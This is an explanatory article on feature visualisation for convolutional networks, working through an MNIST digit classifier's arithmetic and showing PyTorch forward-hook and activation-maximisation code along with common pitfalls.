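# Visualising what the neurons of a convolutional network detect

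## How a convolutional network turns an image into activations

Feature visualisation is a group of methods for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. The methods produce an image that makes the chosen part respond strongly, and a person then tries to work out what the image depicts. Researchers mostly apply them to convolutional neural networks, for many years the standard networks for recognising images. They use them partly to explain what a network has learned and partly to find faults in it, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

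To interpret such an image well, readers need to know some of the arithmetic behind it. A network that recognises handwritten digits is small enough to work through by hand.

### Pixels, filters and channels

A grey image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, every image has 28 rows and 28 columns, giving 784 numbers between 0 (blank background) and 255 (full ink). It is common to divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. According to LeCun, Cortes and Burges in *The MNIST Database*, the digits were written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each digit fits in a 20×20 pixel box, and its centre of mass lies at the centre of the 28×28 field, so a network trained on MNIST never receives a tiny digit or one in a corner. The 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images come from different writers.

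A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The chapter *Convolutions for Images* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives a small example without the bias. The image is 3×3 and holds the numbers 0 to 8, row by row; the filter is 2×2 and holds 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the top left corner, the filter covers 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the output there is 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43.

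A filter's weights determine which patterns produce a large output. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a filter with two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, that slides over an image of a black vertical band (0) on a white background (1). The output is 1 along the band's left edge, −1 along its right edge, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 throughout. Two weights are therefore enough to detect vertical edges. In a real network, the weights start out random and training adjusts them to improve the network's answers, so nobody picks them by hand.

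The output is slightly smaller than the input because the filter has to stay inside the image. The output's side length equals the number of positions the filter can take along one side of the image. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) counts these as the starting position plus all the one-pixel steps to the far side. A filter of width k has n − k + 1 positions along an image of width n, so a 5×5 filter turns a 28×28 image into a 24×24 grid.

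A layer normally has several filters, and each produces its own grid, called a channel. Each number in the grid is the output of one neuron, or unit, and is that neuron's activation for a given image. The neurons of a channel share their weights and differ only in position. If the digit moves two pixels to the right, the pattern of activations moves with it, a property that Fleuret, in *Convolutions*, calls equivariance to translation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that some researchers use "neuron" for a whole filter and its output, while others use it for one position in the grid. The narrower sense is safer, since a single 24×24 channel holds 576 separate activations.

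Two simpler operations usually follow a convolution. ReLU replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example of the black band, this would turn the −1s into 0s, so the channel would mark only the left edge. Max-pooling with a 2×2 window divides the grid into blocks of four numbers and keeps the largest in each. This halves the grid's side length and discards the pattern's exact position.

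Put together, these parts make a complete digit classifier:

| Step | Output | Parameters | Receptive field of one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 28×28 | – | 1×1 |
| 8 filters of 5×5, ReLU | 8 channels of 24×24 | 208 | 5×5 |
| 2×2 max-pooling | 8 channels of 12×12 | 0 | 6×6 |
| 16 filters of 5×5, ReLU | 16 channels of 8×8 | 3,216 | 14×14 |
| 2×2 max-pooling | 16 channels of 4×4 | 0 | 16×16 |
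| Linear layer | 10 logits | 2,570 | 28×28 |

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Each filter in the first convolution has 25 weights and a constant, so the eight filters have 208 parameters. Each filter in the second convolution has a separate 5×5 grid of weights for each of the eight incoming channels, sums the eight results and adds a constant. That makes 8 × 25 + 1 = 201 parameters per filter, and 3,216 for all sixteen. The linear layer connects 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 activations to ten outputs, each with its own constant, which adds 2,570 parameters. The total is 5,994, which is very small by modern standards. The general design still works well on this task. LeCun and colleagues list an error rate of 0.95% for LeNet-5, a larger convolutional network from the 1990s, compared with 12% for a linear classifier.

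The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect a given neuron. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for its width, which starts from 1 and adds, for each layer, the width of its window minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all earlier layers. The first convolution gives 1 + 4 = 5, and pooling adds 1. Since the pooling window moves two pixels at a time, each step in the second convolution spans two pixels of the image, so that layer adds 4 × 2 = 8, bringing the width to 14. A neuron in the second convolution can therefore depend on 14 × 14 = 196 pixels, a quarter of the image. In practice, pixels in the middle of the field affect the neuron much more than those at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*,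 found that the influence follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical region.

### From activations to a class

Each of the ten final outputs is a weighted sum of the 256 pooled activations plus a constant. These outputs are the logits, the network's raw scores for the digits 0 to 9. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the ten scores S into probabilities that add up to 1:

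P(c) = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_0) + exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_9))

If the logit for "3" is 5, the logit for "8" is 3, and the other eight logits are 0, the probability of "3" is about 84%. If the image then changes so that only the logit for "8" falls to 0, the probability of "3" rises to about 94%, even though its own logit is still 5. The probability of a class therefore depends on the evidence for its rivals as well as the evidence for the class itself. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to produce an image that represented one class.

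### The gradient with respect to the pixels

The network computes its logits from the pixels through a chain of simple operations, so we can calculate how any activation would change if a pixel changed slightly. For a neuron with activation a and an image x, the gradient ∂a/∂x is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. If the number for a pixel is 0.3, increasing that pixel's value by 0.1 raises the activation by about 0.03. This estimate holds only for small changes.

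Software computes all 784 numbers in one backward pass. It starts at the chosen neuron and works towards the image, applying the chain rule at each layer. Simonyan and colleagues write out the rule for each kind of layer. A convolution passes the gradient back through its own weights. ReLU passes the gradient where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max-pooling passes the whole gradient to the position that supplied the maximum, and the other three positions get 0. The paths the gradient can take therefore depend on the image, so the same neuron has different gradients for a 3 and for a 7. If the neuron's own ReLU outputs 0, all 784 numbers are 0, and the gradient doesn't show which changes to the image would activate the neuron.

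Training uses the same backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's 5,994 parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An input gradient instead treats the pixels as variable and the trained parameters as fixed, so the network stays the same however a researcher uses the gradient's 784 numbers.

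### Three questions about a trained network

An activation map is the grid of a channel's activations for a particular image, and it shows where in the image the channel fires. Obtaining it requires only running the image through the network and copying out the activations with a forward hook (a function attached to a layer), so no gradient is needed. For an image of a 7, a channel that detects horizontal edges would have high values along the top bar.

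Attribution means identifying which parts of an image were responsible for an output. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels of a real image and displayed its absolute values as a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the logit most. Zeiler and Fergus instead slid a grey patch over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes. The two methods can disagree because the saliency map measures sensitivity to tiny changes, while the grey patch measures the effect of hiding a whole region.

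Both answers apply only to this image. From the activation map of the 7, we can't tell whether the channel responds to long bars, to the ends of strokes, or to any boundary with ink below and blank paper above. Feature visualisation studies what a neuron responds to in general. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain that feature visualisation generates examples of what a network or part of it detects, while attribution studies which part of an example is responsible for what the network does. They also warn that older papers sometimes use "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

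Saliency maps and feature visualisation both rely mainly on the input gradient. A saliency map displays the gradient computed once, at a real image. Activation maximisation, the usual method of feature visualisation, computes the gradient repeatedly, adjusting the pixels slightly each time until the image strongly activates the neuron.

### The search for a preferred stimulus

Neuroscientists were asking what individual neurons respond to before convolutional networks existed. In 1958 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Cells in the retina respond well to small spots, so Hubel and Wiesel projected spots onto the retina and listened to the cortical cells over a loudspeaker. The cortical cells hardly responded. Hubel (1981) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex,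 1955-1978*, that they had an unusually stable recording of one cell but made no progress with it for three or four hours. Then, as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot into the projector, the cell suddenly began firing rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of orientations.

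It took Hubel and Wiesel months to convince themselves that they were not being misled by an optical artefact. A series of neighbouring cells with different preferred orientations persuaded them. These cells, which they named simple cells, did not respond to diffuse light or to a line at right angles to the preferred orientation. The filter with weights 1 and −1 similarly outputs 0 on an even surface and on an edge turned by 90 degrees. The term "receptive field" also comes from neurophysiology.

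Hubel and Wiesel could only find responses to the stimuli they happened to show the cat, and for a month those did not include a line. Nguyen and colleagues see the same weakness in searching a collection of photographs for the ones that excite a unit most, since the most informative image may not be in the collection. In an artificial network, the input gradient shows which changes to the pixels would raise the unit's activation, so the search does not have to rely on chance.

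### Why the weights are not enough

A network also differs from a cat in that every weight can be inspected. In the first layer, this makes it unnecessary to search for the patch that gives a neuron its largest output. Before ReLU, a first-layer neuron computes a sum of 25 products plus a constant. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one with the largest output is a scaled copy of the filter. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the best patch has a 1 under every positive weight and a 0 under every negative one. Either way, the best patch can be worked out directly from the filter, printed as a 5×5 picture. *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that first-layer filters can be viewed as pixels, but that the remaining layers need other methods.

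In the second convolution, a filter has 200 weights, which apply to the pooled activations of eight channels instead of to pixels. A large positive weight on channel 3 means that the neuron's activation rises when channel 3 is active at that position. Showing this as an image requires a pattern of ink that activates channel 3 there and also suits the other 199 weights. Two neighbouring pooled activations have receptive fields of 6×6 pixels that lie two pixels apart, so they share 24 of their 36 pixels, and ink added for one may interfere with the other.

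A neuron in the second convolution has no single filter that can be printed like those of the first layer, because ReLU and max-pooling make the weights that take part depend on the image. With average pooling and no ReLU, the two convolutions would merge into one 14×14 filter. With ReLU and max-pooling, each of the 200 pooled activations is in one of five states: one of its four positions supplies the maximum, or all four are negative and the value is 0. That allows up to 5^200 combinations, roughly 10^140, each with its own 14×14 pattern of effective weights. Some may be impossible for any real image, but there are still far too many to print. To learn what the neuron responds to, a researcher has to put images through the network and read off its activation.

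## Reading a neuron's activation with a forward hook

For each image, the digit classifier computes 1,024 activations in its second convolution (16 channels of 8×8) but returns only the ten logits. A forward hook gives access to the activations without changing the network's code. The examples below use PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. PyTorch calls layers and whole networks "modules" and arrays of numbers "tensors".

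### What the hook does

A user attaches a hook by passing a function to the layer's `register_forward_hook` method. PyTorch then runs that function each time the layer has computed an output. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, describes the order of steps when a module is called. Any pre-forward hooks run first and can change the input. The module's `forward()` method then computes the output, and the forward hooks run before that output goes to the next layer.

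PyTorch passes the function three arguments: the module, its input and its output. The module argument is the layer itself, so one function can serve several layers. According to PyTorch's official guide, *Modules* (2026), the input always comes wrapped in a tuple, even if the layer takes only one tensor, while the output comes as it is. The method's reference entry, in PyTorch's *Module*, adds that the input leaves out keyword arguments unless the user sets `with_kwargs=True`.

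If the hook function returns nothing, the network continues with the original output. Any other return value replaces the output for the rest of the computation. In the official guide's example, a hook adds a small linear layer's input to its output. A researcher could use the same mechanism to set one channel to zero and see which logits fall.

Registering a hook also returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` takes the hook off again. In the guide's demonstration, the layer's output then goes back to exactly what it was before. In the code below, `net` is the digit classifier and `net.conv2` is its second convolution:

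```python
stored = {}

def keep_output(module, input, output):
    stored["conv2"] = output     # keep the layer's output
                                 # nothing returned: the network is unaffected

handle = net.conv2.register_forward_hook(keep_output)

net.eval()                       # evaluation mode
logits = net(image)              # image is 1×1×28×28; the hook runs here
maps = stored["conv2"]           # 1×16×8×8: image, channel, row, column

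handle.remove()                  # once all the reading is done
```

Because the hook is on the convolution, it stores the values before ReLU, some of which are negative. If ReLU is a separate module, a hook on it gives the values after ReLU. Some networks instead apply ReLU as a plain function inside `forward()`, which leaves no module to attach a hook to. The values before ReLU are often more useful for optimisation, because when a neuron's ReLU outputs 0 and blocks the gradient, its negative input usually still has a gradient that can be used to raise it.

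### Keeping the path back to the image

As the network runs, PyTorch records the operations in a graph, which the backward pass follows from an activation back to the pixels. The tensor stored by the code above is still part of this graph. If the user sets `requires_grad=True` on the image before running the network, calling `backward()` on any one of the 1,024 stored numbers gives the gradient of that neuron's activation with respect to all 784 pixels.

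Many examples store `output.detach()` instead, including *Activation Maps*, a tutorial that reads the layers of ResNet-50. Detaching returns a tensor with the same values that is outside the graph and never requires a gradient, as PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* specifies. This is better for someone who only wants to look at the activations, because an attached tensor keeps its part of the graph in memory, and this memory adds up over thousands of images.

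Activation maximisation, however, needs a gradient from the stored activation back to the image, and detaching the activation blocks it. Converting the output to an ordinary array or running the network inside `torch.no_grad()` has the same effect. Copying the output with `output.clone()` does not, because gradients can still pass through the copy.

PyTorch normally raises an error if a program asks for the gradient of a detached tensor, so the mistake is easy to find. It is harder to find if the researcher is optimising the activation together with a penalty on the image, such as one for the total amount of ink. The penalty still has a gradient, so the program runs without an error but only reduces the penalty, which drives the image towards a blank page. A hook that ends with `return output.detach()` can also cause confusion, because it replaces the layer's real output with a detached tensor.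 The logits keep their correct values, but the backward pass from any logit stops at that layer before reaching the image.

### Faults that give wrong activations

Other mistakes produce plausible but wrong numbers. A common one involves the in-place version of ReLU, `nn.ReLU(inplace=True)`, which saves memory by writing its results over its input. If it follows the second convolution, it overwrites the tensor that the hook has just stored, and every negative number becomes 0 before the user reads it. Detaching the tensor does not help, because the detached tensor shares its storage with the original.

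The remedy is to copy the values inside the hook, using `output.detach().clone()` to inspect them and `output.clone()` for optimisation. In *Clone and detach in v0.4.0*, a PyTorch forum discussion, one user questioned the point of a `detach()` that shares its data with the original tensor. The reply was that people usually don't modify the detached tensor, so copying it would take time for no benefit. An in-place ReLU is an exception because the network itself modifies the shared data.

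Forgetting to call `net.eval()` is another frequent mistake. PyTorch modules start in training mode, which changes how two common kinds of layer behave. Dropout sets random activations to 0, so the same image gives different numbers on each run. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's activations depend on the other images in the batch. It also updates its running averages, so passing images through the network changes how it will behave later. The small digit classifier has neither kind of layer, so evaluation mode makes no difference to it, but many larger networks have at least one. Evaluation mode doesn't switch off gradients, so it suits optimisation as well.

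Hooks also stay attached until someone removes them. In a notebook, rerunning the cell that registers the hook adds a second hook and overwrites the variable `handle`, so `handle.remove()` then removes only the newer one. If the hook only stores the output, the duplicate wastes a little time, but if the hook changes the output, the change is applied twice.

A module's hooks run only when the program calls the module itself, as in `net(image)`. Calling its `forward()` method directly skips them. `net.forward(image)` skips hooks on `net`, but the hook on the second convolution still runs as long as the network calls that layer in the normal way. Calling `net.conv2.forward(x)` does skip that hook, so `stored` still holds the previous image's activations, and nothing indicates that they are out of date.

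### Activation maps for one digit

For an image of a 7, the hook on the second convolution stores sixteen 8×8 activation maps, each of which can be displayed as a greyscale image.

Each cell of the map corresponds to a 14×14 region of the image. Counting from 0, the cell in row r and column c covers image rows 2r to 2r + 13 and columns 2c to 2c + 13. The four corner cells therefore cover the four quarters of the image. If a channel has its highest value in the top right corner of the map, something in the top right quarter of the image caused it, but the map doesn't show where in that quarter. The cause could be the corner where the bar of the 7 meets the stem. Neighbouring cells share 12 of their 14 columns or rows, so a single stroke often produces a patch of high values, which is easy to mistake for a large feature.

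The brightness of the picture can also mislead. Plotting software often stretches each map so that its lowest value is black and its highest is white, which makes a channel whose values run from 0 to 0.02 look as active as one whose values run from 0 to 9. Using the same scale for all sixteen maps removes this problem, but the values are still not strictly comparable between channels. If we double a filter's weights and its constant, and halve the weights that the linear layer applies to that channel, every value in the channel's map doubles but the logits stay the same. Comparing values within a single channel, at different positions or for different images, is safer.

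The most active channel isn't necessarily the one that most affects the classifier's answer, because the classifier combines many channels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, also used their grey patch to test the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer. In a picture of a car, that channel responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

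Maps from early layers are usually the easiest to interpret. In *Activation Maps*, each of four photographs produces 64 maps at an early pooling layer of ResNet-50, and many of these clearly follow edges or particular colours. Further into the network, each photograph produces 512 maps that respond to more complicated patterns and textures. Those channels are much harder to name from their responses to only a few pictures.

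### Ranking the test set

One way to learn more about a channel is to run the whole test set through the network and pick out the images that activate the channel most. These are its dataset examples. With the hook still attached, this takes a few more lines:

```python
scores = []
with torch.no_grad():                         # looking only
    for images, labels in test_loader:        # fixed order, no shuffling
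        net(images)
        maps = stored["conv2"][:, 5]          # channel 5: one 8×8 map per image
        scores.append(maps.amax(dim=(1, 2)))  # highest of its 64 activations
top9 = torch.cat(scores).topk(9).indices      # the nine best images
```

The code has to reduce each map to a single number, and the ranking depends on how it does this. Suppose one image gives an activation of 9 in one cell and 0 in the other 63, while another gives 1 in every cell. The first image ranks higher by maximum (9 against 1) but lower by mean (0.14 against 1). Ranking by maximum finds images that contain the channel's pattern somewhere, while ranking by mean favours images that contain it in many places, even weakly. The maximum is the natural choice for a channel that detects one particular corner or junction of strokes.

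Zeiler and Fergus made early use of this kind of ranking. Their network had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For a random selection of its channels, they displayed the nine strongest activations in a separate set of photographs, each beside the patch of the photograph that had produced it. Cropping to the patch removes everything that could not have affected the neuron. For the digit classifier, the patch would be the 14×14 square under the highest cell. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, those in the third to textures such as mesh, some in the fourth to dogs' faces, and some in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. Zeiler and Fergus credit Donahue and colleagues with similar patches from the same year.

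Zeiler and Fergus also argued for using real images instead of searching for a unit's best input by optimisation, which earlier researchers had done and the next section describes. They objected that the result of optimisation depends on careful initialisation and shows nothing about which changes to the image the unit tolerates. Nine real patches show some of those changes. If the patches contain dogs' faces of different breeds and at different angles, the channel evidently responds despite those differences. Other researchers have since tested whether real or optimised images help people more.

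### What dataset examples can miss

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues list several weaknesses of dataset examples. One is the computation needed to run a large collection of images for every neuron, though this is negligible for 10,000 small digits. A more serious problem, mentioned earlier, is that the informative image may be missing. In MNIST, for example, the neuron in the top left corner of a second-layer map covers the first 14 rows and columns of the image, and the outermost few of these hardly ever contain ink. The neuron has weights that apply there, but a ranking of the test set can't show how it would respond to a stroke in the margin.

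If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Nine 7s at the top of a digit ranking could be there because of the bar, the slanted stem or the angle between them. In the fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, the nine patches for one channel seemed to have little in common. They traced each activation back through the network to the pixels that had contributed to it, and found that the channel was responding to grass in the background. A simpler check is to erase part of the image, such as the bar of a 7, and read the activation again. If the activation barely changes, the erased part was not the cause.

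The top nine images may also reflect only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Nine images are less than 0.1% of the MNIST test set, which has around a thousand examples of each digit. Suppose a channel reaches 6.0 for many 7s and 5.5 for many 5s. The top nine would all be 7s, and we might wrongly conclude that the channel detects 7s. Sampling images from further down the ranking would reveal the 5s, but we would then have many more images to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues note that it is already difficult to describe a neuron overall from a large set of images.

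Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making their own test images. *Activation Maps* suggests drawing a simple shape on a grey background and changing one property at a time, such as its colour or size, while recording the activation. For the digit classifier, we could draw a single bar, rotate it in ten-degree steps and plot a channel's response against the angle, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with cats. This separates the effect of orientation from the effects of everything else in a handwritten digit. But it only works if the researcher has already guessed that the channel responds to orientation.

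## Finding the input that maximises an activation

Activation maximisation avoids such a guess by adjusting the pixels themselves. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They looked for the best input of any kind because, although they had considered searching a dataset for the images that excite a unit most, they saw no need to limit the search to images already collected.

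### The problem and the first results

Let h(θ, x) be the activation of one unit in a network with parameters θ when the input is x. Erhan and colleagues looked for

x* = arg max h(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here "arg max" means the input that gives the highest activation. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, so an image with 100 pixels of full ink and the rest blank has a norm of 10. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the training images, so the search could put ink anywhere but couldn't raise the activation just by adding more. They used "activation" to mean the unit's weighted sum plus its constant, before the nonlinear function is applied.

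The experiments on digits used two kinds of network, a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder, both trained without labels on 2.5 million distorted versions of MNIST digits. Neither network was convolutional. Each unit took input from the whole previous layer, so even a first-layer unit could depend on all 784 pixels.

First-layer filters learned from digits often look like strokes. The images for third-layer units were more complicated, and Erhan and colleagues wrote that "some look like pseudo-digits". Feucht and Bau later summarised the results as showing lines and curves in the early layers and entire digits in the late ones, which is a stronger claim than Erhan and colleagues made.

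Erhan and colleagues also tried a different technique on the second layer of the deep belief network, which can generate images as well as process them. They fixed one unit at 1, let the network generate many inputs, and averaged them. The averages almost always had the shape of a digit, while activation maximisation for the same units gave images that looked more like parts of digits. They thought the parts might represent a single unit more accurately, because a generated digit also reflects the other units involved in producing it.

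### The linear case

The best input for a first-layer neuron can be computed directly from its weights. For example, a neuron with two input pixels and weights (3, −4) has the activation 3x₁ − 4x₂. Adding a constant would change every activation by the same amount, so it wouldn't change which input is best.

Suppose first that the input must have norm 1. A weighted sum equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos φ, where φ is the angle between the weights w and the input x. The weights (3, −4) have norm √(9 + 16) = 5 and the input has norm 1, so only the angle can vary. The activation is highest when the angle is zero, so the best input points in the same direction as the weights. This input is (3, −4)/5 = (0.6, −0.8), and its activation is 3 · 0.6 + 4 · 0.8 = 5. For any weights w and input norm ρ, the best input is ρw/‖w‖.

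If each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, as in a real digit, the best input has full ink under the positive weight and none under the negative one. That input is (1, 0), and its activation is 3. If a program rescales its images so that pixels run from −1 to 1, the best input becomes (1, −1), with an activation of 7.

The neuron is the same in all three cases, so the best input depends on which pixel values are permitted as well as on the neuron. This choice also affects what we can learn from the image. With a fixed norm, the size of each pixel shows how large its weight is, whereas with a fixed range for each pixel, only the sign of the weight matters. For example, if a neuron has weights (3, 0.01) and pixels lie between 0 and 1, the best input is (1, 1), which doesn't show that the second pixel hardly matters. With norm 1, the best input is about (1, 0.003).

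Erhan and colleagues allowed negative pixel values, which have no meaning as ink on paper, and displayed them as black, with grey for zero and white for positive values. They also tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 on MNIST, but got worse results. In their view, an image that works like a filter doesn't have to be a possible input. This is reasonable if the aim is to show which pixels raise or lower a neuron's activation, but finding out which digit would activate the neuron most requires an image that the network could receive.

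### Gradient ascent

For a neuron in the second convolution, no such formula exists, so the usual solution is gradient ascent. Starting from some image x₀, the program repeatedly computes the input gradient and moves the pixels a little way along it:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂a/∂xₜ

The step size η sets how far the pixels move. After each step, the program brings the image back into the permitted range by rescaling it to norm ρ, as Erhan and colleagues did, or by clipping each pixel to between 0 and 1.

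For the two-pixel neuron, suppose the input starts at (1, 0), which has norm 1, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is (3, −4), so the first step leads to (1.3, −0.4), and rescaling to norm 1 gives about (0.96, −0.29). This raises the activation from 3 to 4.04. The next two steps raise it to 4.56 and 4.80, and with further steps it approaches 5.

**Step size.** The gradient predicts the effect of small changes only, so a large step can overshoot and lower the activation. Very small steps make the search slow. The right size is hard to know beforehand because gradients vary in size between neurons, although Erhan and colleagues found that one step size worked best for all the units of a layer. Many programs first divide the gradient by its size, so that the researcher directly controls how far the image moves. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*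 (2019), a study of networks that control simulated robots, uses 20 such steps with a step size of 0.1.

*Exercise 12.2*, a programming exercise on an MNIST network, divides the gradient by its root mean square and makes 50 updates with a step size of 1. Each update therefore changes a typical pixel by about 1, which is the full range from blank to full ink, and the exercise never brings the pixel values back into range. The code then shifts and rescales the finished image for display, so the picture looks normal even if its pixel values were far outside the range of any digit.

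Nguyen and colleagues mention stopping the search when the activation reaches a chosen value or after a fixed number of steps. Erhan and colleagues continued until the activation had almost stopped rising. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps for most of its images, but the activation seems to keep rising, ever more slowly, if the search runs for many times longer. A preferred input is therefore the input the search had reached when it stopped, and may not be a true maximum.

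**Starting image.** Most searches begin with random noise. Simonyan and colleagues began with an image of zeros, which represented the average training photograph because they had subtracted that average from every photograph before training. They added the average back to the result. A search can also begin with a real image, and the result may then closely resemble that image.

The starting image matters because the activation can have several peaks, and gradient ascent climbs the one that is uphill from its starting point. Suppose a pixel with value x, between 0 and 1, lies under a weight of −3 at one position of a filter and under a weight of 2 at the next. With all the other pixels fixed, the two outputs are 1 − 3x and 2x, and max-pooling keeps the larger. If x starts at 0.1, the first output is larger, so the search lowers x to 0 and ends with an activation of 1. If x starts at 0.5,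 the second output is larger, so the search raises x to 1 and ends with an activation of 2. The first search has found a local optimum, which no small change can improve even though a better input exists.

To test for this, Erhan and colleagues ran each search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most of the nine gave roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They suggested that the units might have one dominant peak, at least in networks trained on simple images. When they moved from 12×12 patches of natural photographs to 20×20 patches, the searches no longer converged on a single optimum. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless report that, in later work too, different random starts often lead to similar images. This is weaker evidence for a single peak than it may seem, because images of random noise resemble one another much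 more than an image of a 7 resembles an image of a 5. Starting from images of different real digits would be a more demanding test.

**Silent neurons.** A search can also fail at the first step, because a neuron whose ReLU outputs 0 for the starting image has no gradient to follow. Reading the value before ReLU usually helps, unless an earlier layer blocks the gradient. On a blank image, for example, each filter in the first convolution outputs only its constant. If all eight constants are negative, every ReLU in the first layer outputs 0 and no gradient reaches the pixels. Starting from random noise makes this much less likely, since some filters will give a positive output somewhere in the image.

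### The loop in code

The program below searches for the preferred input of one neuron in the digit classifier's second convolution, which is in channel 5 at row 4 and column 4:

```python
net.eval()
net.requires_grad_(False)                    # freeze the weights

stored = {}
def keep_output(module, input, output):
    stored["conv2"] = output.clone()         # before ReLU, still in the graph

handle = net.conv2.register_forward_hook(keep_output)

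image = torch.rand(1, 1, 28, 28, requires_grad=True)       # random noise
optimiser = torch.optim.Adam([image], lr=0.05, maximize=True)

for step in range(500):
    optimiser.zero_grad()                    # clear the previous gradient
    logits = net(image)                      # the hook runs here
    objective = stored["conv2"][0, 5, 4, 4]  # the neuron's activation
    objective.backward()                     # gradient for all 784 pixels
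    optimiser.step()                         # change the pixels
    with torch.no_grad():
        image.clamp_(0, 1)                   # back to the range of real digits

handle.remove()
```

The optimiser receives only the image, so it can't change the network. Freezing the weights as well avoids computing 5,994 gradients that the search doesn't need. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the one already stored with the image, as PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains, so the loop has to clear the old one every time. The setting `maximize=True` is also essential, because PyTorch's optimisers minimise the objective by default and the loop would otherwise find the image that the neuron responds to least.

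The Adam optimiser adapts each pixel's step to the recent size of that pixel's gradient. With a step size of 0.05, its first step moves nearly every pixel with a nonzero gradient by about 0.05, regardless of the gradient's size. A pixel can therefore go from blank to full ink in about 20 steps, so 500 steps leave time for many changes of direction. *Feature Visualization* also uses Adam with a step size of 0.05, though not directly on the pixels.

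The chosen neuron can depend only on rows 8 to 21 and columns 8 to 21 of the image. The other 588 pixels have a gradient of zero and keep their random starting values, so a researcher should crop the result to the 14×14 square before interpreting it. If the image's norm were fixed, the pixels outside the square would fade instead, because rescaling would shrink them after every step.

The researcher can use the test set to check the search. Every test image has pixels between 0 and 1, so the true maximum is at least as high as the neuron's highest activation on any test image. If the loop ends below that value, it has stopped too soon or reached a poor local optimum, and the researcher could run it again from the best test image. However, Nguyen and colleagues warn that maximising the activation alone often produces noise that people can't interpret.

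### Neuron, channel or layer

To search for something else, it is enough to change the line that defines `objective`:

| Objective | Code | What the search raises |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | `stored["conv2"][0, 5, 4, 4]` | One activation at one position |
| Whole channel | `stored["conv2"][0, 5].mean()` | The average of the channel's 64 activations |
| Whole layer | `stored["conv2"].relu().pow(2).sum()` | The squares of all 1,024 activations |
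| Class logit | `logits[0, 3]` | The raw score for "3" |
| Class probability | `logits.softmax(1)[0, 3]` | The probability of "3" |
| Log-probability | `logits.log_softmax(1)[0, 3]` | The logarithm of that probability |

Maximising a single neuron's activation produces one pattern in one place. A channel has 64 neurons that share a filter, and their receptive fields together cover the whole image, so maximising the channel's activation often repeats a pattern wherever it fits. The result isn't simply 64 copies of the single neuron's preferred input, because neighbouring receptive fields overlap and the best patch for one neuron may activate the next one only weakly. The channel search is also easier to start, because it needs a gradient at only one of the 64 positions. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel objective for most of its images.

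In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied the channel objective at different depths of MobileNet, a small convolutional network for photographs, using constraints that reduce noise. The resulting images showed edges and fine textures for channels in the early layers, honeycombs, grids and spirals for those in the middle layers, and patterns that resembled fur, eyes or flowers for those in later layers. Zhu and Cangelosi used the same approach on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. They treated the numbers at one position in every list as a channel.

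The objective for a whole layer comes from DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave a network a photograph, chose a layer and altered the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the first steps made it look more like one, which raised the same activations further, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Lower layers mostly produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced whole objects. The same authors released their code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (2015).

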